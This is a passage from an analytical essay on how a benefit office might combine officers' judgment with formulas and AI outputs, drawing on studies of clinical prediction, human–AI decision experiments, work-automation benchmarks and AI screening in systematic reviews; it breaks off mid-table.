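The evidence for the protocol is mostly indirect. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony drew on hiring research, which found that structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones. This supports parts of the protocol, such as scoring qualities separately, but the research did not test the whole protocol or look at disability benefits. In a fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, people who judged each fact first did worse overall. This is a reason for mild caution, though the participants worked alone and also received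 advice from an AI.

Some of the hiring studies come close to testing the protocol's last step, because companies often have assessors score candidates on separate qualities and then form an overall rating. In one sample of 270 people that Kuncel and colleagues include, a plain average of the scores had a correlation of 0.31 with later job performance, compared with 0.20 for the experts' overall ratings. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an office using the protocol would lose some accuracy by allowing intuition in the last step. The protocol may still be worth using, because people are more likely to accept it than a formula. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) point out that practitioners seldom use formulas to select staff and students, despite the evidence for them.

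### What formulas leave out

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for experts. Suppose a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance of his going near zero, but the table doesn't record broken legs. Benefit files contain many facts of this kind, such as the fact that all of a claimant's recorded successes at dressing happened in the afternoon.

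Meehl accepted that experts notice such things, but replied that one can still count how often they are right when they depart from the formula. Kuncel and colleagues report that experts' insights beyond the formula typically add almost nothing to its accuracy. Presumably people also see broken legs where there are none, and these mistakes cancel out the benefit of spotting real ones. However, these studies mostly tested experts on information that had already been turned into scores, whereas an officer with a 180-page file can find facts that no score contains.

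An older objection is that averages don't apply to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that a particular young offender does not have an 80% chance of reoffending merely because 80% of similar offenders do. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be useless too. Hill seems right about prediction, but a claimant is also entitled to a decision based on her own circumstances, and the fact that most similar people don't qualify is a poor reason to refuse her.

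Value judgments are a more serious problem for formulas. Burgess could count who broke parole, but often no agreed fact shows whether a woman "cannot dress without help". A formula fitted to past decisions would reproduce the office's past mistakes more consistently. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that experts can set the weights where data are scarce. This also works for benefits, and everyone can see the weights and argue about them. But whoever chooses them is making a value judgment about thousands of claims at once.

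Finally, someone has to be accountable for the decision. A claimant can argue with an officer, and the officer can change her mind. Recht quotes a critic who calls reoffending scores an opaque system that affects people's fundamental rights, though Burgess had hoped his point system would make parole fairer and less political. Recht adds that formulas meant to support experts can erode their expertise and take over decisions meant to be left to them. An officer who mostly confirms scores might eventually lose the ability to judge cases without them.

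### Adding an AI's opinion to one's own

The older research compares the expert's judgment with the formula's, but an officer with an AI usually has both. The standard reference on such combinations is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

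Those experiments used systems that are now old, and AI outperforms the person more often now than it did then. The 2026 clinical comparisons described earlier, in which doctors with AI did worse than the model alone, fit the same pattern. But results vary a lot around the average, and some newer studies have found that people and AI together did better than either alone.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI alone was better than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own readings, and treated the two as independent evidence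 although both came from the same image.

This second mistake is *double-counting*, and a benefit office is badly exposed to it. Take the clinic whose software copied "dresses unaided" into five letters. Suppose an officer starts with no view either way, and that a real observation of the claimant dressing herself is twice as likely if she doesn't qualify as if she does. After one observation the odds are 2 to 1 against the claim, a probability of 67%. Five independent observations would multiply the odds five times:

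2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1, or 97%.

The correct figure is still 67%, because there was only one observation. If the AI's summary also describes her as independent and the officer counts that as a sixth piece of evidence, the officer's estimate reaches 98%.

All five of the AI's outputs come from one file, so they are bound to overlap. Agreement between the timeline and the summary should therefore not make the officer more certain. A formula that simply adds points for each record has the same problem, because it would count the copied phrase five times. A formula fitted to many past cases does better, because it gives little extra weight to records that repeat one another.

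Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

### When the AI is wrong

Relying too much on AI can do more damage than relying on it too little, as the radiologists did. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe their experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did this without help, with an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, with the AI's notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

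The researchers measured how well participants told emergencies from other cases. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without help. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A 100% drop presumably means that they were no more worried about the emergencies than about the other patients. Many of the cases that misled the AI were easy for nurses working alone. Adding the AI's notes, which showed the evidence behind its predictions, made no significant difference, even when the predictions were wrong.

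An average would hide the harm from misleading predictions. If every prediction were either very good, with a gain of about 60%, or very misleading, with a loss of about 108%, the AI would improve the average as long as fewer than 36% of predictions were misleading. An AI that misled nurses in one case in twenty would look like a great success, even though the patients in those cases would be much worse off than before. The participants were mostly students, and experienced nurses might be better at resisting misleading predictions, though the researchers say that experience does not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes.

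### Who should answer first

A common suggestion for preventing over-reliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several arrangements in four studies of medical diagnosis. At least two of the studies used a simulated AI with a fixed share of wrong answers.

| Arrangement | Knee MRI | Heart ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
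|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| People see the AI's answer first | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| People answer first, then see the AI's | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| A second person decides if the AI disagrees (simulated) | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

In both studies that tested the order, people were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer first. When the 14 radiologists who read knee scans gave their own diagnosis first, the AI, which was right 80% of the time, raised their accuracy only from 76% to 77%. They may have been reluctant to abandon a diagnosis they had already written down. The ECG result is less certain, because the two orders were tested on separate groups drawn from only 44 people, who differed in expertise. However, answering first worked well for spine X-rays, where people with the AI's help were much more accurate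 than either they or the AI had been alone.

The last row of the table is the most interesting for an office. The AI never shows anyone its answer. It compares its answer with the first person's, and if they differ, a second person judges the case without knowing about the disagreement. If people are right with probability H and the AI with probability A, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

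H × A + (1 − H) × A × H + H × (1 − A) × H.

The three terms cover three cases: the first person and the AI are both right; only the AI is right, and the second person agrees with it; or only the first person is right, and the second person agrees with her. For knee scans, the terms add up to an accuracy of 87%, which is what Cabitza and colleagues found. For ECGs, they add up to 64%, worse than the AI alone, because a second opinion helps little when people are right only 54% of the time.

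Cabitza and colleagues only simulated this arrangement, by drawing at random from judgments that people had already made. In endoscopy the formula predicted 89% and the simulation gave 85%, perhaps because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same videos. The arrangement also needs more staff. The first person and the AI disagreed on 32% of the knee scans, and each of those cases would need a second radiologist.

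### Comparing three ways of deciding

A fair comparison between a person alone, a person with AI and an AI alone requires knowing which decisions were right, which is often impossible. For example, a judge who imposes cash bail never learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show how to get around much of this problem.

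Their data come from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. For each arrested person, a formula called the Public Safety Assessment turns age and criminal history into risk scores, and a second formula uses those scores to recommend either cash bail or release without it. The trial randomly determined whether the judge saw the recommendation.

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. She can release someone who then commits a crime, which is visible, or impose bail on someone who would not have committed one, which is not. But because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Everybody in that share was either released without incident, which is visible, or subjected to unnecessary bail. So if releases without incident go up by some amount, unnecessary bail must have gone down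 by the same amount:

change in unnecessary bail = − (change in releases without incident).

Suppose that in 1,000 cases without recommendations, the judge releases 700 people, and 150 of them commit a crime. In another 1,000 cases, this time with recommendations, she releases 720, and 160 of them commit a crime. Mistaken releases rise by 10. Releases without incident rise from 550 to 560, so cases of unnecessary bail fall by 10. The total number of mistakes is unknown, but it is the same with and without recommendations.

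The formula alone is harder to assess because it never decided any cases. If the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended bail, the outcome shows which of them was right, but if the judge imposed bail and the formula recommended release, we can't tell. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst results the formula could have produced. The range is narrow enough to be useful because in most disagreements the formula's recommendation was stricter than the judge's decision.

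In 1,891 first-arrest cases, seeing the formula's recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. The formula alone would have imposed considerably more unnecessary bail than the judge did. If unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime, the judge was clearly better overall. At lower weights, the data don't show which was better, but no weighting the researchers tried favoured the formula. An older language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.

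This is an exception to the pattern Meehl found. The judge probably knew things about the cases that the formula left out. The cut-off for the recommendation may also have been too strict, and a more lenient one might do better. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases and present the results as an illustration of the method. They also define a right decision only by what would happen after release, which leaves out any harm or benefit from bail itself.

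### Who should combine the findings, and how to check

In the benefit office, a rule already governs part of how findings are combined, because the law sets the conditions for the benefit. The officer can record a finding on each condition, and a program can then work out what follows. She uses her judgment to make the findings, when she has the file in front of her and can look for unusual facts that a formula would miss. If her decision doesn't match her findings, the program can prompt her to correct one or the other before the claimant receives a letter.

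Where the findings need weighing, a formula is a sensible default if the office has enough trustworthy decisions to fit or at least test it. The officer should be able to depart from it if she gives written reasons. Following Meehl, the office can then count how her departures turn out. It only has to check the claims on which she and the formula disagree, since the others can't affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 120 of 1,000 claims, and a panel that doesn't know which decision was whose sides with the officer on 45 and with the formula on 75. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Her departures lead to 30 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 claims than the formula alone would, and her reasons may show which kinds of departure to discourage.

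If the office chooses at random which claims come with the AI's outputs, Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can reduce the work of judging whether the outputs help. Comparable groups of claims should include about the same number of people who don't qualify, and each of those people gets either a correct refusal or a mistaken award. So a panel that reviews only the refusals can also tell whether mistaken awards have gone up or down. The panel has to review all the refusals or a random sample of them, rather than rely on appeals, because claimants choose which decisions to challenge.

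The office should report results separately for claims where the AI's outputs were right and claims where they were wrong. Otherwise it will miss the kind of harm that the nursing experiment found. In a smaller test, officers can decide each claim once before seeing the AI's outputs and again afterwards. Over-reliance is the share of correct first decisions that officers change to match a wrong output. Under-reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that they keep even though the AI was right. Because deciding first changes how people use the AI, another group should see the outputs from the start, as officers would in daily use.

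All of this depends on the panel's verdicts, which are also overall judgments and just as prone to noise. The office can have two panels separately judge some of the same claims. If they disagree on 10% of them, a difference of one or two points between officers with and without the AI may be due more to noise in the panels' verdicts than to the officers' performance.

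## Tests of single sub-tasks compared with tests of whole jobs

Judging whole decisions takes two panels and hundreds of files, so an office will be tempted to rely on good sub-task scores instead. That is safe only if results on sub-tasks predict results on whole jobs well. AI companies and researchers have tested many models on both, though seldom to compare the two.

### One document or a whole project

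GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests AI on single work products, such as a spreadsheet, a report or a presentation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 1,320 well-specified tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations. An expert in the field compares the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

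Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In results OpenAI published later, the best model won or tied about 74%.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. The freelancers supplied the original brief, the input files and their finished work, and three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as equally good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). These were mostly cheap projects, and together they accounted for 1.2% of the total the freelancers had charged.

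That figure is now far out of date. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a best result of 41.3%, for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The two benchmarks differ in many ways besides whether they test single sub-tasks or whole jobs, so the gap between 74% and 41% can't be attributed solely to the AI having to do the whole job.

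| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI delivers | One work product | Every file the client ordered |
| Kind of work | Digital occupations in nine large sectors, including government and finance | Freelance work, much of it design, audio and video |
| Who judges | An expert who doesn't know which version is the AI's | Three evaluators, with the freelancer's version as the reference |
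| What counts as success | The expert prefers the AI's version, or (in one of two published measures) calls a tie | A client would accept the AI's version as at least as good |

The same score also means different things on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. An AI exactly as good as the professionals in GDPval might win 40% of comparisons, lose 40% and tie the rest. It would score 40% if only wins count and 60% if ties count too. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI that always matched the freelancers would score 100%. An output can also lose a GDPval comparison and still be usable, or win because the professional's version was poor.

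Different GDPval scores may also come from different graders, since OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks with an automated grading service. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), so there is no official figure to compare with that model's 21%.

GDPval's tasks are not especially small, either. In runs by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. An AI that passes has already combined a fair number of steps by itself.

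### Why the projects failed

Still, in late 2025 models were approaching experts on GDPval while agents failed almost every freelance project. The difference could arise because a project succeeds only if every part does. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each of five independent parts would complete all five about 3% of the time. But if this were the explanation, most failed projects should have contained plenty of good parts.

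Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons for about 400 judgments, and the results suggest a simpler explanation. About 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or empty files. In one typical failure, the client asked for an eight-minute video and received an eight-second one, which anyone checking that file on its own would have rejected.

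Inconsistencies between the files affected only 15%, making them the least common of the four kinds of fault. For example, an agent might draw a house from several angles and change the house each time. Sub-task tests miss this kind of fault because every drawing could pass a test of single drawings. It might become relatively more common as agents get better at the separate pieces.

The skills models had shown in narrower tests predicted which projects they could complete. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts, while agents struggled with work that required checking and correcting complicated visual results. But nobody could have predicted from the narrower tests that the overall completion rate would be 2.5%.

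### The same models on longer tasks

A cleaner comparison keeps the source of the tasks fixed and makes the tasks longer. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) comes close to this. It is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and it tests whether the maintainers of a software project could accept an AI's changes. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code and 67% more files than those in the previous version. Six models have scores on both versions.

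| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 (larger tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

On the smaller tasks, less than eight points separated the first model from the last, and a buyer might reasonably have chosen on price. On the larger tasks, the gap was almost 22 points, and SWE-2 dropped from third place to last. Task size may not be the only cause, because Cognition also made the grading stricter, and a solution that fails a "blocking" criterion gets zero, however good the rest is. But whole jobs differ from exercises partly because the finished product has to meet a stricter standard.

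OpenAI's figures on its own researchers are more encouraging. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, without human help, complete the tasks that researchers give them. In October 2026 they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

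If a long task were two shorter ones in a row, with independent chances of failure, the agents should have completed about 21% of the long tasks (0.46 × 0.46), but they did much better. In March they completed 13%, where multiplication would give 5%. Perhaps agents notice and repair some of their own mistakes. The failures may also cluster in certain tasks that are hard throughout, or researchers may only hand over a long task when they expect it to go well. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but they are a reason not to treat the product of sub-task scores as a forecast.

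### What an average hides

The 46% is an average over different kinds of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. A manager who knew only the average would misjudge how much to trust the agents with either kind of task.

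As with the legal memos, the average also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the rise from 23% in March to 46% in October could come from choosing tasks better. Any such gain helps the people doing the work, but a benefit office can't treat it as evidence that the agents have improved.

These results also cover only parts of the research process. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, discussing earlier figures from the company, says it is unclear whether the agent activity has produced equally large gains in scientific output. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power. Over the previous six months, more than half of the *successful* tasks in the longer band had needed at least one human intervention.

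Some important parts of research were never given to the agents as tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment in interviews and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered. This may be changing, because they also credited the agents with helping to find key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a benefit office, the equivalent is the officer's sense of what to look for in a file, which no success rate will include if nobody delegates it.

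Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We?*, found an even wider spread within single assignments. They gave language models 97 problems from a Chinese postgraduate contest in mathematical modelling, where contestants turn a messy practical problem into mathematics, solve it with a program and check the answer. The models came close to experts at understanding the problem. They scored roughly 4 to 6 out of 10 for choosing assumptions and building and solving the mathematical model, and 2 to 3 for writing the code and checking the results.

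The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, several versions of Qwen and OpenAI's o4-mini. Current systems are much better at code, so the scores are out of date. The order of the stages is the more lasting problem. Readers see the strong part first, and after a convincing account of the problem they may scrutinize the weak part less. Liu and colleagues also found that the models rarely went back to fix a poorly justified assumption once later work depended on it.

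### Adding people

These scores all come from AI systems working largely alone. In the Oxford trial of medical advice and the 2026 clinical comparisons described earlier, people using an AI model did worse than the model did alone, so a model's score can overstate what its users will achieve.

Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluations at Work*, see this as a general weakness of AI benchmarks, most of which score one reply to one request. As a parallel, they cite research finding that the entrance exam for American medical schools predicts how students do on later multiple-choice exams, but not in their first year of residency or when an assessor watches them with patients. Many AI benchmarks use questions from this kind of exam.

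Their alternative is to study the person and the AI working together, and to split the task into parts only for the analysis. People work on a financial valuation with a language model over many turns of conversation. The researchers divide the valuation into sub-tasks and map how these depend on each other. They can then trace what the person asked about at each turn, and how much of the AI's reply ended up in the finished work, by looking for matching numbers, shared words and similar meaning.

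People who used more of the AI's material generally produced better valuations. The link was weaker when the replies were incoherent, covered too many sub-tasks at once, or were too far from what the person already knew. This is a statistical analysis of how people used the replies, so it doesn't prove that pasting in more AI text improves a valuation. Skilled users may get better replies and recognise which ones are good.

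The benefit office's map would be short. The timeline depends on the extraction, the summary depends on nearly everything, and the search for rules needs little more than the type of benefit and the claim date. If Lepine and colleagues' result applies here, an officer might do better receiving the five outputs one at a time, in the order the map gives, than all in one long message. The office could test this easily, because the outputs would stay the same.

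### Splitting the grade but not the work

End-to-end tests require someone to grade long, complicated work, and a single overall mark can be a poor guide to its quality. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) keeps the task whole and splits only the grading. In its method, DeCE, a language model grades answers to legal questions separately for *precision*, which is how much of the answer is accurate and relevant, and *recall*, which is how much of the required content the answer includes. The model draws up the criteria for each question from an expert's reference answer.

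DeCE's scores correlated with experts' judgments at 0.78, compared with 0.35 when a language model gave each answer one overall score. Older automatic measures, which mostly count shared words, reached 0.12. Experts had to revise about 12% of the criteria the model wrote.

Suppose the warehouse worker's summary should contain ten points. One system gives eight of them correctly and nothing else, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 80%. Another gives all ten but adds four statements that are wrong or irrelevant, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 71%. An overall mark might rate the two systems equally. The officer can check the extra statements against the file if she has time, but she may never find out about the two missing points. Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off among real systems, with general-purpose models stronger on recall and specialised ones stronger on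 precision.

Liu and colleagues had even more trouble with overall marks. An existing marking scheme, which used the same broad headings for every problem, gave most of the modelling reports between 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10, including some with clear failures. Its marks varied too little to show which reports to trust. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with experts was 0.012, compared with 0.673 for a new scheme with separate criteria for each part of each problem. The comparison somewhat favours the new scheme, because the experts scored the reports against the same criteria.

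Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, tried detailed checklists for the freelance projects but dropped them because a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The difference probably comes from the type of work. An expert can list what a legal answer must contain, and a senior officer can do the same for a summary of a benefit file, but nobody can write a complete list of what makes a logo good or a claimant's account believable.

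### Where tests of whole jobs are weak

Tests of whole jobs also leave out some kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, as well as work whose results take time to appear. These exclusions are sensible for a benchmark, but a good deal of a benefit officer's work is of these kinds. An AI could therefore score 100% on the index and we still wouldn't know how it would handle a claim.

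The score also depends largely on which jobs are tested. The best model scored 12% on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of demanding professional work published in the same month as the 41.3% result. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government. Neither score measures how much work AI can do in general.

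Even two tests of long professional tasks can rank the same systems differently. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. These figures imply that GPT-6 Astra was 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2, practically a tie. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra. Scoring details may explain some of the discrepancy, since Fable's score on Agents' Last Exam leaves out nine tasks where a fallback model stepped in. Still, an organisation that chose its supplier from one benchmark alone would have formed a very different impression depending on which one it used.

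The software around a model also affects its results a great deal. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the freelance projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it used a graphical interface. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard setup and 99.9% with another. The July results on the Remote Labor Index came from newer models and better agent software, so both contributed to the rise since 2025.

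When nearly every attempt fails, pass rates are also a poor guide to which system is better. In October 2025, the lowest pass rate was 0.8% (two projects) and the highest was 2.5% (six). Mazeika and colleagues therefore showed evaluators two agents' versions of the same project and asked which was closer to acceptable. These comparisons showed steady improvement from older models to newer ones while all the pass rates were close to zero. An office could compare two systems this way even if both produce unusable summaries, although it might be wiser to wait for a better one.

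Finally, somebody has to judge the finished work, usually in much less time than it took to do. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each freelance project. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, which sounds reassuring, but almost every project was a failure. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree just as often:

0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 ≈ 94%.

The figure therefore can't show that they recognised the same successes. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's deliverables become more complex. Chance agreement will also be a problem for a benefit office's panels. If two panels each find 5% of decisions wrong, they will agree on about 90% of claims by chance alone, so the office needs to check how often both flag the same decisions as wrong.

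## Medical evidence reviews, where AI is measured stage by stage

Medicine has a lot of finished work to test AI against. A *systematic review* collects all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, using a method its authors write down in advance. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, the editor-in-chief of Cochrane, which publishes such reviews, says that these reviews inform clinical practice and public-health guidance. An error in one can lead health systems to spend money on ineffective or unsafe treatments.

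Reviewers divided this work into stages long before language models existed, and each stage leaves a record, such as a list of included trials or a table of their results. Researchers can use these records as reference answers.

| Stage | What an AI can do | How researchers can score it | The most serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Suggest search terms or look for studies itself | Share of a published review's studies that it finds | Missing a trial, because later stages rarely recover it |
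| Screening | Sort abstracts, then full papers, into relevant and irrelevant | Sensitivity and specificity (explained below) | Excluding a trial that belongs in the review |
| Data extraction | Copy results and group sizes out of each paper | Share of values that are right, wrong or missing | A wrong result for a trial that carries a lot of weight |
| Risk-of-bias rating | Rate how far flaws in a study could have distorted its results | Agreement with expert raters | Rating a badly flawed trial as sound |
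| Synthesis | Write code that pools the results, or draft a summary | Repeat the calculation and check the text against it | Pooling trials that are too different to combine |
| Certainty rating | Suggest how much confidence the pooled result deserves | Agreement with experts | Rating weak evidence as strong |

### Two kinds of screening mistake

Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 40 describe trials that belong in the review. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of the 40 that the screener keeps. *Specificity* is the share of the other 4,960 that the screener throws out.

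A wrongly kept record usually wastes only a few minutes, because the people who read the full paper notice that it doesn't fit. If they miss it, it can distort the result, but it remains in the review, where others can still spot it. A wrongly excluded trial tends to stay lost because nobody looks at the rejected records again. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally. If 40 of 5,000 records were relevant trials, a screener that rejected every record would be 99.2% accurate but find none of the trials.

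The best-known recent test is reported in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It evaluated otto-SR, a workflow that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini-high for extraction. On 32,357 records from five published reviews, otto-SR screened with 96.7% sensitivity and 97.9% specificity, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers. In the invented search, otto-SR would miss one or two of the 40 trials and keep about 104 irrelevant records, while the researchers would miss about seven trials and keep about 94 irrelevant records.

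The human screeners in this comparison did surprisingly badly. The otto-SR project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes their workflow as "dual", meaning that two people screened the records. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* found three earlier studies of human screeners, in which individuals had sensitivities of 47% to 90% but pairs missed at most 1% of eligible studies. So the pairs that otto-SR beat performed more like individuals. Three studies are not many, but they are a reason to doubt that otto-SR would beat an experienced pair by 15 points.

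The reference answers are also imperfect. For screening, Cao and colleagues used the original reviewers' final decisions. If those reviewers had overlooked an eligible trial, an AI that correctly kept it would be marked wrong.

Other studies show how much results vary. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a scoping review from October 2026, lists one test in which GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 96.2% and another in which it had 42%. Results differed more between reviews than between models, so a good score on a heart disease review is weak evidence of how a model will do on a brain injury review. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) tested three older models on five reviews. At the abstract stage, Llama 3.1 found 90% to 100% of the relevant studies, depending on the review, and removed 62% to 97% of the reading. Qwen 2.5 removed more of the reading but found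 only 77% to 89% of the studies. In the review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026), two models run on local computers found 67.5% and 80% of the relevant studies, too few for them to exclude studies on their own.

Screening can't recover a trial that the search missed. *The 52.7% Problem* (Pacheco-Torgal, 2026) describes MetaSyn, a benchmark built from 442 published reviews and about 140,000 articles, including deliberate look-alikes that break a review's rules. The search step could supply at most 90.9% of the right studies. If otto-SR then kept its usual 96.7% of those, the two stages together would find about 88% of the right studies, or about 35 of 40 trials.

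AI could be most useful as a second screener. According to Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, a person who screens abstracts alone has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Suppose that the AI misses 3.3%, and that the team keeps every record that either of them wants. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only

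0.13 × 0.033 ≈ 0.4%

of relevant studies. A vague abstract can mislead a person and an AI alike, so the true figure is probably higher, but it can't exceed the AI's own 3.3%. The price is more irrelevant papers to read.

### Extraction and risk of bias

For data extraction, Cao and colleagues had blinded adjudicators settle the reference answers instead of relying on the original reviews. In such studies, blinding normally means that adjudicators don't know which answer came from whom. On 4,495 data points from 495 studies, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and people 79.7%. With an average of about nine data points per study, otto-SR would get all of them right for about half of the studies, and people for about 13%, if errors were independent. Both shares would be higher if errors cluster in badly written papers.

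*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that models rarely extracted false information but often left out key details. Instructions tailored to the review raised recall by up to 15%.

Some wrong values distort a review's results far more than others. Many trials report either a standard deviation, which describes how much patients differ, or a standard error, which describes how precisely the trial measured the average. In a trial with two groups of 100 patients, each with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error for each group is 2. If the AI records 2 as the standard deviation for both groups, the usual formula gives the trial 100 times the weight it should.

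The scores above mostly compare an AI with people, but review teams will usually have a person check the AI's work. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested that arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*. Some reviewers extracted data in the traditional way, others verified data extracted by a version of Claude, and blinded adjudicators judged the results. According to the study's preprint, the test took place within six reviews already under way, so the conditions were realistic. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that classifying errors required subjective judgment and that they had trouble tracking time consistently.

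Risk-of-bias ratings have even less definite reference answers, because experts often disagree about them. Cao and colleagues again used blinded adjudication, on 345 studies from 12 reviews. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, otto-SR scored 0.98 with the standard tool for randomised trials and 0.74 with the tool for studies of diagnostic tests. As with the freelance projects, a score as high as 0.98 can simply mean that most studies got the same rating.

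### When two missing trials matter

If AI screening has 95% sensitivity, it misses an average of two trials in a review that should include 40. Reviewers usually combine the trials with a formula, so they can calculate exactly how the missing ones change the result. A benefit office can't calculate how missing evidence changes an officer's overall judgment.

Suppose each of the 40 trials of a drug has 100 patients on the drug and 100 on a placebo. In total, 320 of 4,000 patients die on the drug (8%) and 400 of 4,000 on the placebo (10%). The AI misses two trials that were unfavourable to the drug, each with 12 deaths on the drug and 10 on the placebo. Without them, the death rate is 7.8% on the drug (296 of 3,800) and still 10% on the placebo, a change too small for any doctor to treat patients differently.

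Now suppose that 38 of the trials are small and the missing two are large.

| Trials | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 38 small trials | 152 of 1,900 (8.0%) | 190 of 1,900 (10.0%) |
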